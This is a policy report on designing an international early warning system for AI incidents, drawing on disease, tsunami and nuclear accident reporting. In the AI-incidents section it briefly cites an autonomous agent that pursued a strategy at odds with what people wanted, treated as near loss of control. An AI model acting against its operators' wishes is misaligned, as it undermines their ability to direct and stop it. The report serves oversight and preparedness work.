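# Designing an international early warning system for AI incidents: lessons from pandemics, tsunamis and nuclear accidents

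## What are the three systems, and what is an AI incident?

An early warning system detects a danger, assesses it, sends a warning and prepares the recipients to act. Most are national or local. A few are international because they cover dangers that start in one country and do much of their harm in others. Three of these international systems have operated for decades. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), countries report disease outbreaks and other health threats to the World Health Organization (WHO). The Pacific tsunami warning system sends forecasts, chiefly from a US-run centre in Hawaii, to the countries around the ocean. Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention), countries report nuclear accidents to one another and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

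Artificial intelligence (AI) creates a similar problem. A company may train a model in one country while people use it in many others. The engineers who first notice a serious failure may have no foreign government to contact, and may have good commercial reasons to keep quiet. Researchers have begun to draw on the older systems. For example, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, modelled one of their tests for AI incidents on the IHR's short list of diseases that countries must always report.

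### Four steps and two channels

*Early warning system*, a definition from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), divides such a system into four elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, warnings from an official source, and preparedness to respond. During an event, the system works in four steps. Someone detects a sign of danger, and someone uses existing knowledge of the risk to assess whether it is real and how far it could spread. An official body then issues a warning, and the recipients act on it if they have prepared. According to UNDRR, a failure in one element can make the whole system fail, so a country with excellent detectors but no evacuation plan gains little from them. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) applies the same scheme to storms, tsunamis, disease outbreaks and technological accidents.

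An alert channel, one of two kinds of route for messages about a danger, carries urgent messages about an event still in progress. The IAEA's alert channel is a secure online platform called the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). IAEA's *From Preparedness to Resilience* describes its use on 1 January 2024, when a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Ishikawa Prefecture in Japan at 07:10 UTC. Just over an hour later, the IAEA's emergency manager received a message that the earthquake might have affected six nuclear power plants. At midday Japan reported that all its plants were operating normally, and other countries received the update within seconds of its posting. The first message was incomplete and the danger did not materialise, but the message came early enough to give anyone who needed to act the morning to do so.

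A learning channel carries later reports on failures and near misses, so that others can avoid them. Candour and detail matter much more than speed. In civil aviation, as Gomez and colleagues note, international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons on reporting from nine safety-critical industries and treats the anonymity of reporters as one of seven design choices. Anonymity may suit a learning channel, since people admit more when nobody can punish them for it, but it is a drawback in an alert channel, because recipients will want to contact the reporter. The Early Notification Convention obliges a state that has reported an accident to answer an affected state's questions promptly, as far as it reasonably can.

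### The International Health Regulations

The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, adopted the first version of the IHR in 1969. It covered six diseases, and amendments in 1973 and 1981 cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague. A new disease therefore fell outside the rules however fast it spread. The Pan American Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)* recounts that the Assembly asked for a thorough revision in 1995. Eight years later SARS, a previously unknown respiratory disease, spread from China to other continents before most governments understood what it was. The epidemic made the long-requested revision urgent. *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a fact sheet from the public health organisation Resolve to Save Lives, is therefore only partly right to credit SARS with prompting it.

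The revised rules took effect on 15 June 2007. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* states that they are binding international law. They no longer depend on a list of named diseases and apply to any event, whatever its origin, that might become a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm that WHO's Director-General can declare. Such an event could be an accidental or deliberate release of biological, chemical or radioactive material or, presumably, an outbreak engineered with the help of AI.

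Each country detects health threats, makes the first assessment and reports to WHO through its National IHR Focal Point. WHO gathers the reports, monitors other sources for signs of trouble, informs the other countries and coordinates the response. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, the rules bind 196 countries, including all 194 WHO members.

The Assembly amended the rules again in 2024, but the amended text, in force since 19 September 2025, applies to only 182 of the 196 parties. The United States rejected it. In *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the Department of Health and Human Services claimed that the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns, whereas WHO describes its role in an emergency as recommending measures to member states. The Trump administration then declared on 22 January 2026 that the country had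 left WHO, and the United States no longer considers itself bound by any version of the IHR. *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), from the US health policy organisation KFF, reports that WHO has questioned whether the United States can complete its exit while it still owes dues. Argentina has also given notice of withdrawal. An AI warning system built on a treaty would face the same risk of countries rejecting its rules or withdrawing, and the United States is home to several of the leading AI developers.

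### The Pacific tsunami warning system

On 1 April 1946 an earthquake off Alaska's Aleutian Islands sent waves across the Pacific. About five hours later they reached Hawaii, where nobody expected them, and killed more than 150 people. In 1949 the United States opened a warning centre near Honolulu, the forerunner of today's Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (PTWC). In May 1960 the strongest earthquake ever recorded struck Chile. Its tsunami killed people in Hawaii and then, almost a day after the earthquake, in Japan. A purely American centre was not enough for tsunamis that could cross the whole ocean. In 1965 the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, part of UNESCO, set up a group to coordinate warnings among the Pacific countries, with the Hawaiian centre as its hub.

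More than 40 countries now take part, though no treaty obliges them to. The system depends on the commission's decisions and on governments' willingness to share readings from their seismometers and sea-level gauges. The PTWC, part of the US National Weather Service, issues forecasts, and each government decides whether to order an evacuation. A warning system can therefore run for sixty years without binding law, at least where governments have no reason to hide the events it monitors.

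### The Early Notification Convention

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive fallout across much of Europe. Swedish workers detected it with their own instruments before the Soviet government had admitted to an accident. Five months later, on 26 September, the IAEA's General Conference adopted the Early Notification Convention at a special session in Vienna. The convention needed the consent of only three states, so it entered into force just a month later, on 27 October. Few treaties are adopted and take effect so quickly. This one did partly because the IAEA already existed and the Soviet Union was a member.

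The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) covers accidents involving reactors, fuel and waste facilities, and some other activities under a state's jurisdiction. It applies when an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state must then notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. It must also notify the IAEA, which passes the message on. Every party names a contact point, an office that can send and receive such messages at any hour.

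The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre handles the agency's side of the work, with 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, of which 132 are states and four are organisations, including WHO and the WMO. Of the states, 31 have at least one operating nuclear power plant. The platform that supports the treaty has users in more states than the treaty covers, 173 IAEA members in all, and the IAEA encourages countries to report smaller events on it even where no rule requires them to. National authorities also meet in Vienna every two years to discuss how the arrangements are working. The twelfth meeting drew 268 participants from 113 countries, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Cooperation on Nuclear Emergency Preparedness*.

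### AI incidents, hazards and near misses

People use "AI incident" for anything from a biased hiring tool to a cyberattack, so the term needs a definition before anyone can build a warning system around it. The most widely discussed definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment.

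An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm of those kinds. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, count as hazards. Perset and Aranda also grade events by severity. A serious AI incident involves, for example, a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a serious AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may be more than it can handle with its own resources. Each country can decide what "serious" means.

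These definitions are very broad, which matters for an alert system in two ways. First, they can cover events that don't call for an urgent international alert, such as training a model on copyrighted books. OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* deals with the slower job of understanding such events, which is work for learning channels. Second, the breadth is useful because a series of events can count as one incident, so small harms can add up to a large one. Gomez and colleagues cite the sexualised deepfakes that users made with the chatbot Grok without the consent of the people shown, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Millions of these images together rate as a severe harm, even though a single image might rate as moderate.

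The other feature is the distinction between an incident and a hazard. An incident requires harm, and a warning sent after harm has occurred helps only the people it has not yet reached. The tsunami centre detects earthquakes, which are hazards to distant coasts. The Early Notification Convention also applies when a release is likely but has not yet happened. An AI alert channel would therefore mostly carry warnings about serious hazards, even if people still called it an incident system.

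An early warning system for AI might carry reports of events such as misuse, malfunction, theft and loss of control. Misuse counts as use under the OECD's definition of an AI incident. Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten cases and placed a state-sponsored espionage campaign, in which hackers relied on AI, in the category that calls for international coordination. The case closest to a malfunction involved a platform for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which had left a database exposed. The damage was slight but could have been severe, and they placed the case one level down, among events that other countries should hear about.

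None of the ten cases involves theft, so consider a hypothetical one. An intruder copies the weights of a frontier model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Anyone with the copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards, but the theft has not yet hurt anybody. Under the OECD's wording, it is most naturally read as a "hazard", although stealing a model is not obviously developing or using it. Gomez and colleagues would escalate such a theft immediately, without waiting for proof of harm.

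They would do the same when a developer loses control of a model, meaning the developer can no longer direct or stop it. The nearest real case they examined was an autonomous agent that acted on a strategy at odds with what people wanted from it. By their criteria, that case reached only the middle category, short of a full loss of control.

### How the four dangers differ

How hard it is to warn about a danger depends less on its severity than on who learns of it first and what they could lose by reporting it. Seismometers in many countries record a large earthquake within minutes, so no government could keep one secret. A reactor accident begins inside a building that the operator controls, and an outbreak often begins in a clinic that answers to the local health ministry. In both cases, the people who know first can expect to suffer for reporting it. The stated purpose of the IHR includes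 avoiding "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade", which suggests that a country reporting an outbreak risks losing travel and trade.

AI incidents look most like reactor accidents at the start, because the developer may be the only party that sees the triggering event. But Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer often cannot see the harm that follows, because it happens outside the developer's own systems. In such cases, no single party sees both the cause and the damage. Unlike a reactor, which stays in one place, a stolen model can also run anywhere with enough computing power. The times in the table below are rough, and those for AI are the least certain because there have been few serious cases.

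| | Viruses | Tsunamis | Reactor accidents | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the event first? | Doctors and laboratories in the country of the outbreak | Seismometers and sea-level gauges in many countries | The plant's operator, then neighbours' radiation monitors if the release spreads | Usually the developer or the company running the model, sometimes the victim |
| Who controls the source? | Nobody, though local health authorities can slow the spread | Nobody | The operator, under its own government | The developer, until it publishes the weights or someone steals them |
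| How long does a warning give? | Days to weeks | Minutes near the earthquake, up to about a day across the Pacific | Hours to days, depending on distance and wind | Anything from almost no time in an automated attack to months after a theft of weights |
| Does a warning cost the sender anything? | Yes: lost trade and travel | Very little, apart from lost trust after false alarms | Yes: blame, claims for damages, public fear of nuclear power | Yes: lost customers, legal exposure, secrets given away to rivals |

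## How do these systems detect danger?

Staff at a tsunami centre read the instruments themselves, so they don't need a government to tell them about an earthquake. WHO is partly independent too, because its analysts search the news for outbreaks that no country has reported. Of the three, the IAEA relies most on governments to report accidents, although radiation monitors in other countries can reveal a release afterwards.

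### From an earthquake to a forecast

The Pacific Tsunami Museum's *Tsunami Forecasting*, which draws on a talk by the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center scientist Gerard Fryer, describes how the centre works. The scientists on duty first use seismometer readings to work out when and where an earthquake struck, how deep and large it is, and whether it lies under or near the sea. They then calculate when a wave would reach each coast and check sea-level gauges for evidence that a wave exists. If the earthquake's magnitude passes a threshold, they send a message. According to the museum, the first bulletin takes 10 to 20 minutes for an earthquake on the Pacific Rim and 2 to 5 minutes for one in Hawaii.

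The first bulletin often goes out before anyone knows whether there is a tsunami. An earthquake causes a large tsunami only if it raises or lowers enough of the seabed to move the water above it, and a quick magnitude estimate can't show whether that happened. According to the US National Academies, sea-level readings are the only rapid way to confirm a tsunami far from the source.

The best of these readings come from DART (Deep-ocean Assessment and Reporting of Tsunamis) stations. Each has a pressure sensor on the seabed and a buoy that relays its data by satellite. A passing tsunami may raise the open ocean by only a few centimetres, too little for a ship's crew to notice, but the extra water presses on the sensor. *Deep-ocean Assessment and Reporting of Tsunamis (DART®) Description*, from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, explains that a station normally reports one water height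 for every 15 minutes. When its software detects an unusual change, it switches to a reading every 15 seconds for the first few minutes and then to one-minute averages. Gauges on harbour piers measure the water level at the coast. NOAA's *Tsunami Warning Centers* says that detecting a tsunami takes between five minutes and two hours, depending on how far the nearest instrument is from the source. Forecasters then feed the seismic and sea-level data into models, along with maps of the seabed and the shore, to estimate how high the water will rise at each place.

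Arrival times are the easy part. A tsunami's wavelength is far greater than the depth of the ocean, and the speed of such a wave depends only on gravity and depth:

speed = √(g × depth)

Here g is 9.81 metres per second squared. In water 4,000 m deep, the wave travels at √(9.81 × 4,000), or about 198 metres per second (713 km/h). It takes 7,000 ÷ 713 = 9.8 hours to reach a coast 7,000 km away, so even if confirmation takes the full two hours, people there have more than seven hours left. But if the coast is only 100 km from the source, across water that averages 1,000 m deep, the wave arrives in about 17 minutes, possibly before the PTWC's first bulletin.

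The formula for a tsunami's speed doesn't include its height, so a forecaster can know almost to the minute when the wave will arrive and still be badly wrong about how big it will be.

### Japan's first estimate in 2011

A tsunami can reach Japan's coast within minutes of an earthquake, so the Japan Meteorological Agency built its warning system for speed. In 2011 the system had about 280 seismometers and a database of simulated tsunamis. After a large earthquake, a computer picked the simulation that best matched the location and magnitude, and the agency issued forecast wave heights for each of 66 stretches of coast.

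On 11 March 2011, Japan's tsunami warning system issued its first warning on schedule but underestimated the earthquake, which struck at 14:46. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013), the agency estimated the magnitude at 7.9 and issued the warning at 14:49, with forecast tsunami heights of 6 m for Miyagi Prefecture and 3 m for Iwate and Fukushima. The true magnitude was 9.0, which means the earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as estimated. Later surveys found traces of water 16 m up at one place in Iwate. Around 20,000 people died or went missing.

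The quick method measures the strongest shaking in seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds. Those waves hardly grow once an earthquake passes magnitude 8, because the extra energy goes into waves with longer periods. The method was also quick because it used little data. Scientific American's *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates* notes that the system used only the first minute, which tends to understate an earthquake that lasts longer. Nobody had a reason to distrust the estimate of 7.9, because research had led the agency to expect an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area.

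The backup, a more accurate magnitude that takes about 15 minutes to calculate, also failed because the shaking had pushed most of Japan's broadband seismometers off their scales. At about 15:10, a buoy 10 km off the city of Kamaishi recorded a sharp rise in the sea. Because of this reading, the agency raised its forecast four minutes later to more than 10 m for Miyagi and 6 m for Iwate and Fukushima. It took about 50 minutes to calculate a magnitude of 8.8, using seismic data from around the world.

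Yet the agency's own observatory at Matsushiro, which used a system meant for earthquakes overseas, calculated the correct magnitude of 9.0 ten minutes after the shock, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *Correct magnitude of March 11 quake not used in tsunami warnings*. That was 18 minutes before the first upgrade. An official told the newspaper that the agency could not have used the figure even if someone had passed it on, because it was not part of the routine.

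Since March 2013, when the first estimate of a very large earthquake looks unreliable, the Japan Meteorological Agency has assumed the largest earthquake expected in the area. It warns of a "huge" tsunami without giving a height, and adds numbers later. This will presumably produce more false alarms, but the agency accepts an early overestimate because if the first warning is too low, a power cut may stop the correction from reaching anyone. The agency also installed three DART buoys and 80 seismometers that can withstand violent shaking.

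### Tsunamis without an earthquake

The system's 2011 error involved the kind of event it was designed for, but some tsunamis have causes it was never designed to detect. *Hunga-Tonga Hunga-Ha‘apai Eruption and Tsunami* (Kong, Aliaga and colleagues, 2022) reports that large earthquakes where one tectonic plate slides under another generate more than 80% of the world's tsunamis. Warning systems concentrate on these earthquakes, but landslides, volcanoes and sudden changes in air pressure cause many of the other tsunamis.

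On the evening of 22 December 2018, the south-western flank of Anak Krakatau, a volcano in Indonesia's Sunda Strait, collapsed into the sea during an eruption. The volcano was 338 m high before the collapse and 110 m after, according to the European Geosciences Union. The wave killed more than 400 people on the coasts of Java and Sumatra. People there had felt no earthquake, and the local seismic network registered an event of only about magnitude 3.3, according to TheScienceBreaker, a site where scientists summarise their research. No warning went out. In The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia has no early warning system for volcanic tsunamis* (2018), the disaster agency's spokesman gives the lack of such a system as the reason.

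Scientists knew about this danger. Kompas' *Krakatau Early Warning* (2018) cites a catalogue of 19 historical tsunamis in the strait, three of which came from Krakatau or Anak Krakatau. The Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Child of Krakatoa Awakes* notes that in 2012 researchers modelled a collapse of the volcano's flank, and that the simulated waves reached the shore in about half an hour, much as the real ones did.

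Indonesia had no working tsunami buoys at the time. David Rothery, a geoscientist at Britain's Open University, told AFP (2018) that even a buoy right beside the volcano would have given minimal warning. That seems too pessimistic if the waves took half an hour to arrive, since Japan's agency issues warnings in three minutes. But a buoy would have helped only if someone had been ready to treat its signal as an alarm even without an earthquake. TheScienceBreaker suggests that real-time analysis of slow ground movements could also have shown that the flank was collapsing.

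The eruption of Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai on 15 January 2022 tested the whole Pacific system. The volcano, 60 km from Tonga's main island, exploded at 04:14 UTC. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's letter *Interim Volcano-generated Tsunami Alert Products and Procedures* states that the PTWC had never had to respond to such an event. In Tonga, staff of the weather service saw the ash cloud from the airport, heard the blasts and felt the shock wave. They broadcast an evacuation order on the radio at 04:30, 16 minutes after the explosion and three minutes after the first wave reached the gauge in the capital, Nuku'alofa.

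Forecasters elsewhere had less data. The Nuku'alofa gauge showed a wave of about 1.2 m at 04:47 and stopped working at 05:30, so nobody could tell whether the waves were still growing. Japan's forecasters saw only small waves at other stations near Tonga and judged there was no threat. They issued a warning at 15:15 UTC, eleven hours after the explosion, after waves of up to 0.9 m had reached the outlying island of Chichijima. The water later rose by more than a metre in places and damaged boats, but nobody in Japan was hurt.

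The difficulty arose partly because the explosion sent out two kinds of waves. A pulse of air pressure circled the globe at about 1,127 km/h and raised small waves in the sea. These travelled faster than the formula for an ordinary tsunami predicts, and arrived first. The larger waves followed at the usual speed, so anyone who mistook the small early waves for the tsunami would have concluded that it was harmless.

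Chile did better with much the same information. Its forecasters tracked the wave across the ocean with DART stations, compared the readings with those from the 2011 tsunami and issued a warning for their coast. Kong and colleagues conclude from such experiences that countries need as many real-time sea-level readings as they can get. Limited procedures hindered other countries. In *Update of the Hunga-Ha’apai, Tonga Eruption Event and Tsunami*, Garaebiti and Moihoi (2022) note that Pacific islands' warning procedures covered only tsunamis caused by earthquakes, and they list the islands' first advisories between 05:50 and 09:25 UTC. The wave killed three people in Tonga, and people also died in Peru, on the far side of the ocean.

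According to IOC's *PTWC Procedures and PTWS Products for Hunga Tonga*, the PTWC began using interim procedures for future tsunamis from the Hunga Tonga volcano in March 2022, and its member countries made them permanent in September 2023. A different volcano could still cause a tsunami that no one expects.

### Searching the news for outbreaks

Instruments cannot detect an outbreak from across an ocean, so WHO searches for reports of one. Two older services showed how to do this. ProMED, founded in 1994, circulates reports of unusual illness that specialists check and comment on. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), started in 1997, uses software to scan news in several languages. WHO's main tool now is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). According to WHO's *EIOS collaboration*, it draws on tens of thousands of public online sources and processes hundreds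 of thousands of articles a day. EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security* reports that more than 110 countries also use it. WHO's analysts combine this material with information from official sources, such as national focal points, health ministries and other UN agencies.

Almost nothing these systems scan leads to further action. WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) publishes counts of "raw signals", which are all the items scanned, and "categorised" signals, which have passed a threshold for closer assessment.

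| Bulletin and week in 2026 | Raw signals | Categorised | Escalated | New events verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, 15–21 June | 666,000 | 36 | 23 | 4 |
| WHO, 22–28 June | 760,000 | 26 | 19 | 5 |
| WHO, 29 June–5 July | 672,000 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| WHO, 17–23 August | 604,275 | 31 | 21 | 2 |

Over the four weeks, that comes to roughly one verified event per 200,000 signals. Hundreds of articles may describe the same outbreak, and most concern outbreaks that WHO already knows about, so this ratio is not a false alarm rate. The outcomes of events that WHO considers serious enough to log are a better measure. From 2001 to 2020, WHO logged 7,321 such events and confirmed 68% of them (WHO, 2022). Another 15% were within normal levels of disease, 7% posed no international risk, and WHO couldn't verify 5% because the national authorities supplied no information. The log includes events that countries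 reported themselves, so the share of informal reports that prove real is probably lower than 68%.

This kind of search can pick up dangers that nobody has named in advance. The June signals included a "not yet diagnosed disease" in Africa and a missing radioactive source in the Americas. But the search depends on sources that WHO doesn't control. According to a 2025 EIOS newsletter, new ProMED reports stopped reaching the system when ProMED moved to paid subscriptions. The search may also find little about an outbreak in a place with few journalists and poor internet access.

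### The Ebola test that missed Ebola

Laboratory tests are much more precise than news reports, but much narrower. In April 2026 people began dying of a haemorrhagic illness in Ituri, a province in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The first samples went to the laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, on 30 April. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, head of the country's biomedical research institute, told Michigan Public (2026) that they tested negative for Ebola, as did more samples about two weeks later. The laboratory used a GeneXpert, the machine that the country's Ebola surveillance mainly relied on. The patients had the Bundibugyo species of the virus, but as MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains, the machine's test detects only the species behind most past epidemics.

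A false negative of this kind can do more harm than having no test, because it gives doctors a reason to look for another cause. Scientists in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May with a broader test. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths (WHO, 2026). The WHO Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern the next day. WHO's *Alert and response* (2026) reports that the country had 11,197 confirmed cases and 5,471 confirmed deaths by 11 November.

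It is impossible to say how much of that toll an earlier positive result would have prevented, because WHO also blamed armed conflict, other infections with similar symptoms and health workers who did not suspect Ebola. But WHO received an alert on 5 May, ten days before there was a positive laboratory result. The alert described an unknown illness with high mortality that had killed four health workers in four days.

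That alert is more like the sea-level readings from Hunga Tonga than the GeneXpert result. A cluster of deaths and a rising sea level are effects that can be detected whatever their cause. A magnitude threshold or a test for one virus responds to a known cause, and can warn earlier and more clearly when the danger is the expected one. When it isn't, only the effects can be detected, and by then the harm may have started. Designers of AI incident alarms will have to decide how much to rely on each kind of detection.

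### Radiation monitors

Radiation is easier to detect than waves or viruses, because instruments can pick up tiny amounts of it and the mixture of radioactive substances can help identify the source. National networks mainly use two types of instrument, automatic probes and air samplers. The probes measure outdoor gamma radiation and report it within minutes. Germany has about 1,700 of them, and European countries share their readings through a common platform. Air samplers draw large volumes of air through a filter, which a laboratory then analyses. They can find traces far too weak for a probe to detect, but the results take longer.

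The most sensitive global network is designed to detect nuclear explosions rather than accidents. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs it under a treaty that has still not entered into force. CTBTO (2025) reported that 301 of the 321 planned stations were in place by the end of June 2025. Most detect vibrations in the ground, sea or air. According to CTBTO, the full network includes 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive material and 16 laboratories that help identify it. In the design described by Padoani, Cella and colleagues, 40 of the 80 stations can also detect radioactive noble gases, which pass through particle filters. A particle sample takes about three days to collect, rest and measure, so it is of little use for urgently warning people who live near a plant.

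The network has proved useful beyond its original purpose, and sharing existing sensors costs far less than building a second network. Global Issues' *CTBTO’s Verification System Thwarts Nuclear Tests* (2016) notes that the network's seismic and underwater stations send data to tsunami centres in real time, and that its radiation readings can help after accidents like Fukushima in 2011.

Radiation monitors in other countries can detect an accident without the consent of the country where it happened. Swedish workers detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident, and in 2017 stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106 from a release that no government had reported. A government that expects its neighbours to find out anyway has less to gain from silence than it would under a system that relied on self-reporting alone.

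A monitor abroad detects radiation only after it has escaped and the wind has carried it there. A warning would be most useful earlier, when the operator knows that a reactor is losing its cooling and may release radiation in six hours. The operator is also needed to confirm that nothing is wrong. After the Ishikawa earthquake in January 2024, normal readings from foreign monitors could not have shown whether the plants were safe or just hadn't leaked yet.

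## What must a country report, and how quickly?

The IHR and the Early Notification Convention both require a country to report a danger before anyone can be sure it will cross a border. Under the IHR, officials check an event against a list of diseases, answer four questions about it and must tell WHO within 24 hours. Under the convention, they make one broad judgment and must act on it at once. Countries in the Pacific tsunami system rarely need to report an earthquake.

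### The duty to notify WHO

The main duty is in Article 6 of the IHR, which WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces with the latest changes marked. A country must assess events on its territory using the flowchart in Annex 2, and notify WHO of every event that "may constitute" a PHEIC. Officials therefore only have to decide whether an event could be an international emergency, not whether it is one. The country must also tell WHO what health measures it has taken, and keep sending details such as laboratory results, case and death counts, and the help it needs.

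If a country has evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that could become a PHEIC, Article 7 requires it to give WHO all the relevant public health information, whatever the event's "origin or source". A government that suspects a laboratory accident or an attack therefore has little room to withhold facts.

Officials often know too little to complete the flowchart. Under Article 8, they should then keep WHO informed and consult it, and they can ask WHO to help assess the evidence. *IHR brief 2* describes this consultation as a confidential dialogue. Officials can use it to raise a doubt early without making a formal notification, which probably makes the first message easier to send.

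A country may also have to report a danger that began somewhere else. If it finds an imported case of a disease that could spread internationally, Article 9 requires it to tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. The same applies to contaminated goods and to animals that carry an infection. So when a traveller falls ill after flying home, WHO may hear about the outbreak even if the country where it started does not report it.

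### Annex 2 and its four questions

Four diseases go straight to WHO, even if there is only one case: smallpox, polio, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and several other diseases don't have to be reported every time, but officials must always put them through the flowchart's questions. They must do the same for any other event of potential international concern, including one whose cause nobody knows. The questions are:

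1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A country must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the four questions is yes. Annex 2 breaks these into eleven smaller questions, and a yes to any of them counts as a yes to the main question it falls under. Some are easy to satisfy. For example, enquiries from foreign officials or the international media count as a sign that trade or travel restrictions may follow. However, the annex describes its examples as guidance, so a government can disagree with them.

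In an invented example, a hospital in a border town of 40,000 people admits 14 patients with severe pneumonia in ten days. Four die, two of them nurses. Tests for influenza and the known coronaviruses are negative. The first patient, a cattle trader, came back from abroad a week before he fell ill. Since the doctors have not found any of the four diseases that countries must always report to WHO, officials turn to the questions.

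| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Health workers are among the dead, and the town normally sees far fewer such cases | Yes |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Nobody knows the cause | Yes |
| Risk of international spread? | The illness is spreading locally, and the first patient had recently been abroad | Yes |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Countries restricted travel during SARS, a similar event | Yes |

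The country must notify WHO even without a diagnosis, and its answers to the first two questions were enough to require this. The same reasoning applies to the early alert from Ituri in 2026, because an unknown illness that kills health workers is both serious and unusual by the annex's examples.

Now suppose the hospital has only two patients, both survive and neither has travelled. The event is still unusual because its cause is unknown. Whether the country must report it depends mostly on whether two cases have "the potential to have a high public health impact", and competent officials could easily disagree about that.

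### When the 24 hours begin

The 24 hours run from the "assessment of public health information", not from the first illness or the first report by a doctor, so the trader may have been ill for weeks by the time WHO is told. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* explains that a country has 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify WHO. If the hospital's report reaches the health ministry at 9 a.m. on Monday, the ministry must finish its assessment by 9 a.m. on Wednesday and tell WHO by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

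The treaty text is less clear than this timetable. The 48 hours appear in Annex 1, which lists the capacities each country must build and also says that a country should be able to notify WHO "immediately" after its assessment. In *Updating the International Health Regulations*, Patel and George describe a WHO consultation which found that countries misunderstood the time limits and that some were unsure whether they needed a laboratory-confirmed diagnosis before notifying. A country that waits for laboratory confirmation will probably miss both limits, and Patel and George think the limits are unrealistic in most cases anyway.

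A bigger weakness is that the country controls when the 24 hours begin. The deadline doesn't start until officials have assessed the event, and outsiders seldom know when the ministry received the first report. Even an official who is willing to notify WHO may lack the facts. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* drew answers from 121 countries' focal points in 2019. Most knew how to notify WHO, but they had trouble getting information or cooperation from other ministries.

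The deadline also doesn't cover the time before anyone notices an outbreak. WHO has recently promoted a set of targets, called 7-1-7, that includes this earlier period (Talwar and Kirk, 2026, *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023*). A country should detect an infectious disease threat within seven days, tell its public health authorities within one day and begin its response within another seven. A country that misses these targets does not break any rule.

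### Do officials apply the questions consistently?

Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested how officials use Annex 2. Between November 2009 and January 2010 they asked the national focal points of 193 countries to assess ten invented events, and 142 completed the survey. For each event, the officials answered Annex 2's four questions and said whether the country should notify WHO. Seven public health experts did the same, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five of them gave it.

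The experts agreed that five of the ten events were notifiable, and for these the median share of officials who agreed with them was 82%. For the four events the experts judged not notifiable, the median was only 51%. A typical official agreed with the experts on four of the five notifiable events but only two of the four that were not notifiable. The experts could not agree about the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people, but 78% of the officials would have reported it.

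Officials could judge the obvious cases by common sense. They agreed that drinking water heavily contaminated with arsenic was serious, and that blast and burn injuries from an accident would not spread to other countries. They disagreed about a moderate rise in dengue, because the annex doesn't say how large a rise must be to count as serious. They had the most trouble judging the risk of international spread. Their answers split almost evenly ten times in the survey, and five of those splits were about this risk.

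At least once, 64% of the officials also broke the annex's simplest rule by making a decision that did not follow from their own answers, such as not notifying after answering yes to two questions. This happened in 15% of all assessments. Breaking the rule seems to have helped. If the officials had always followed it, the typical official would have correctly held back only one of the four non-notifiable events, and would not have caught significantly more of the notifiable ones.

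Practice may explain part of the differences. About 70% of the officials had used Annex 2 less than once a month in the past year, or not at all. Officials who used it more often, and those from richer countries, agreed more with the experts. But these two factors together explained only 15% of the variation in scores.

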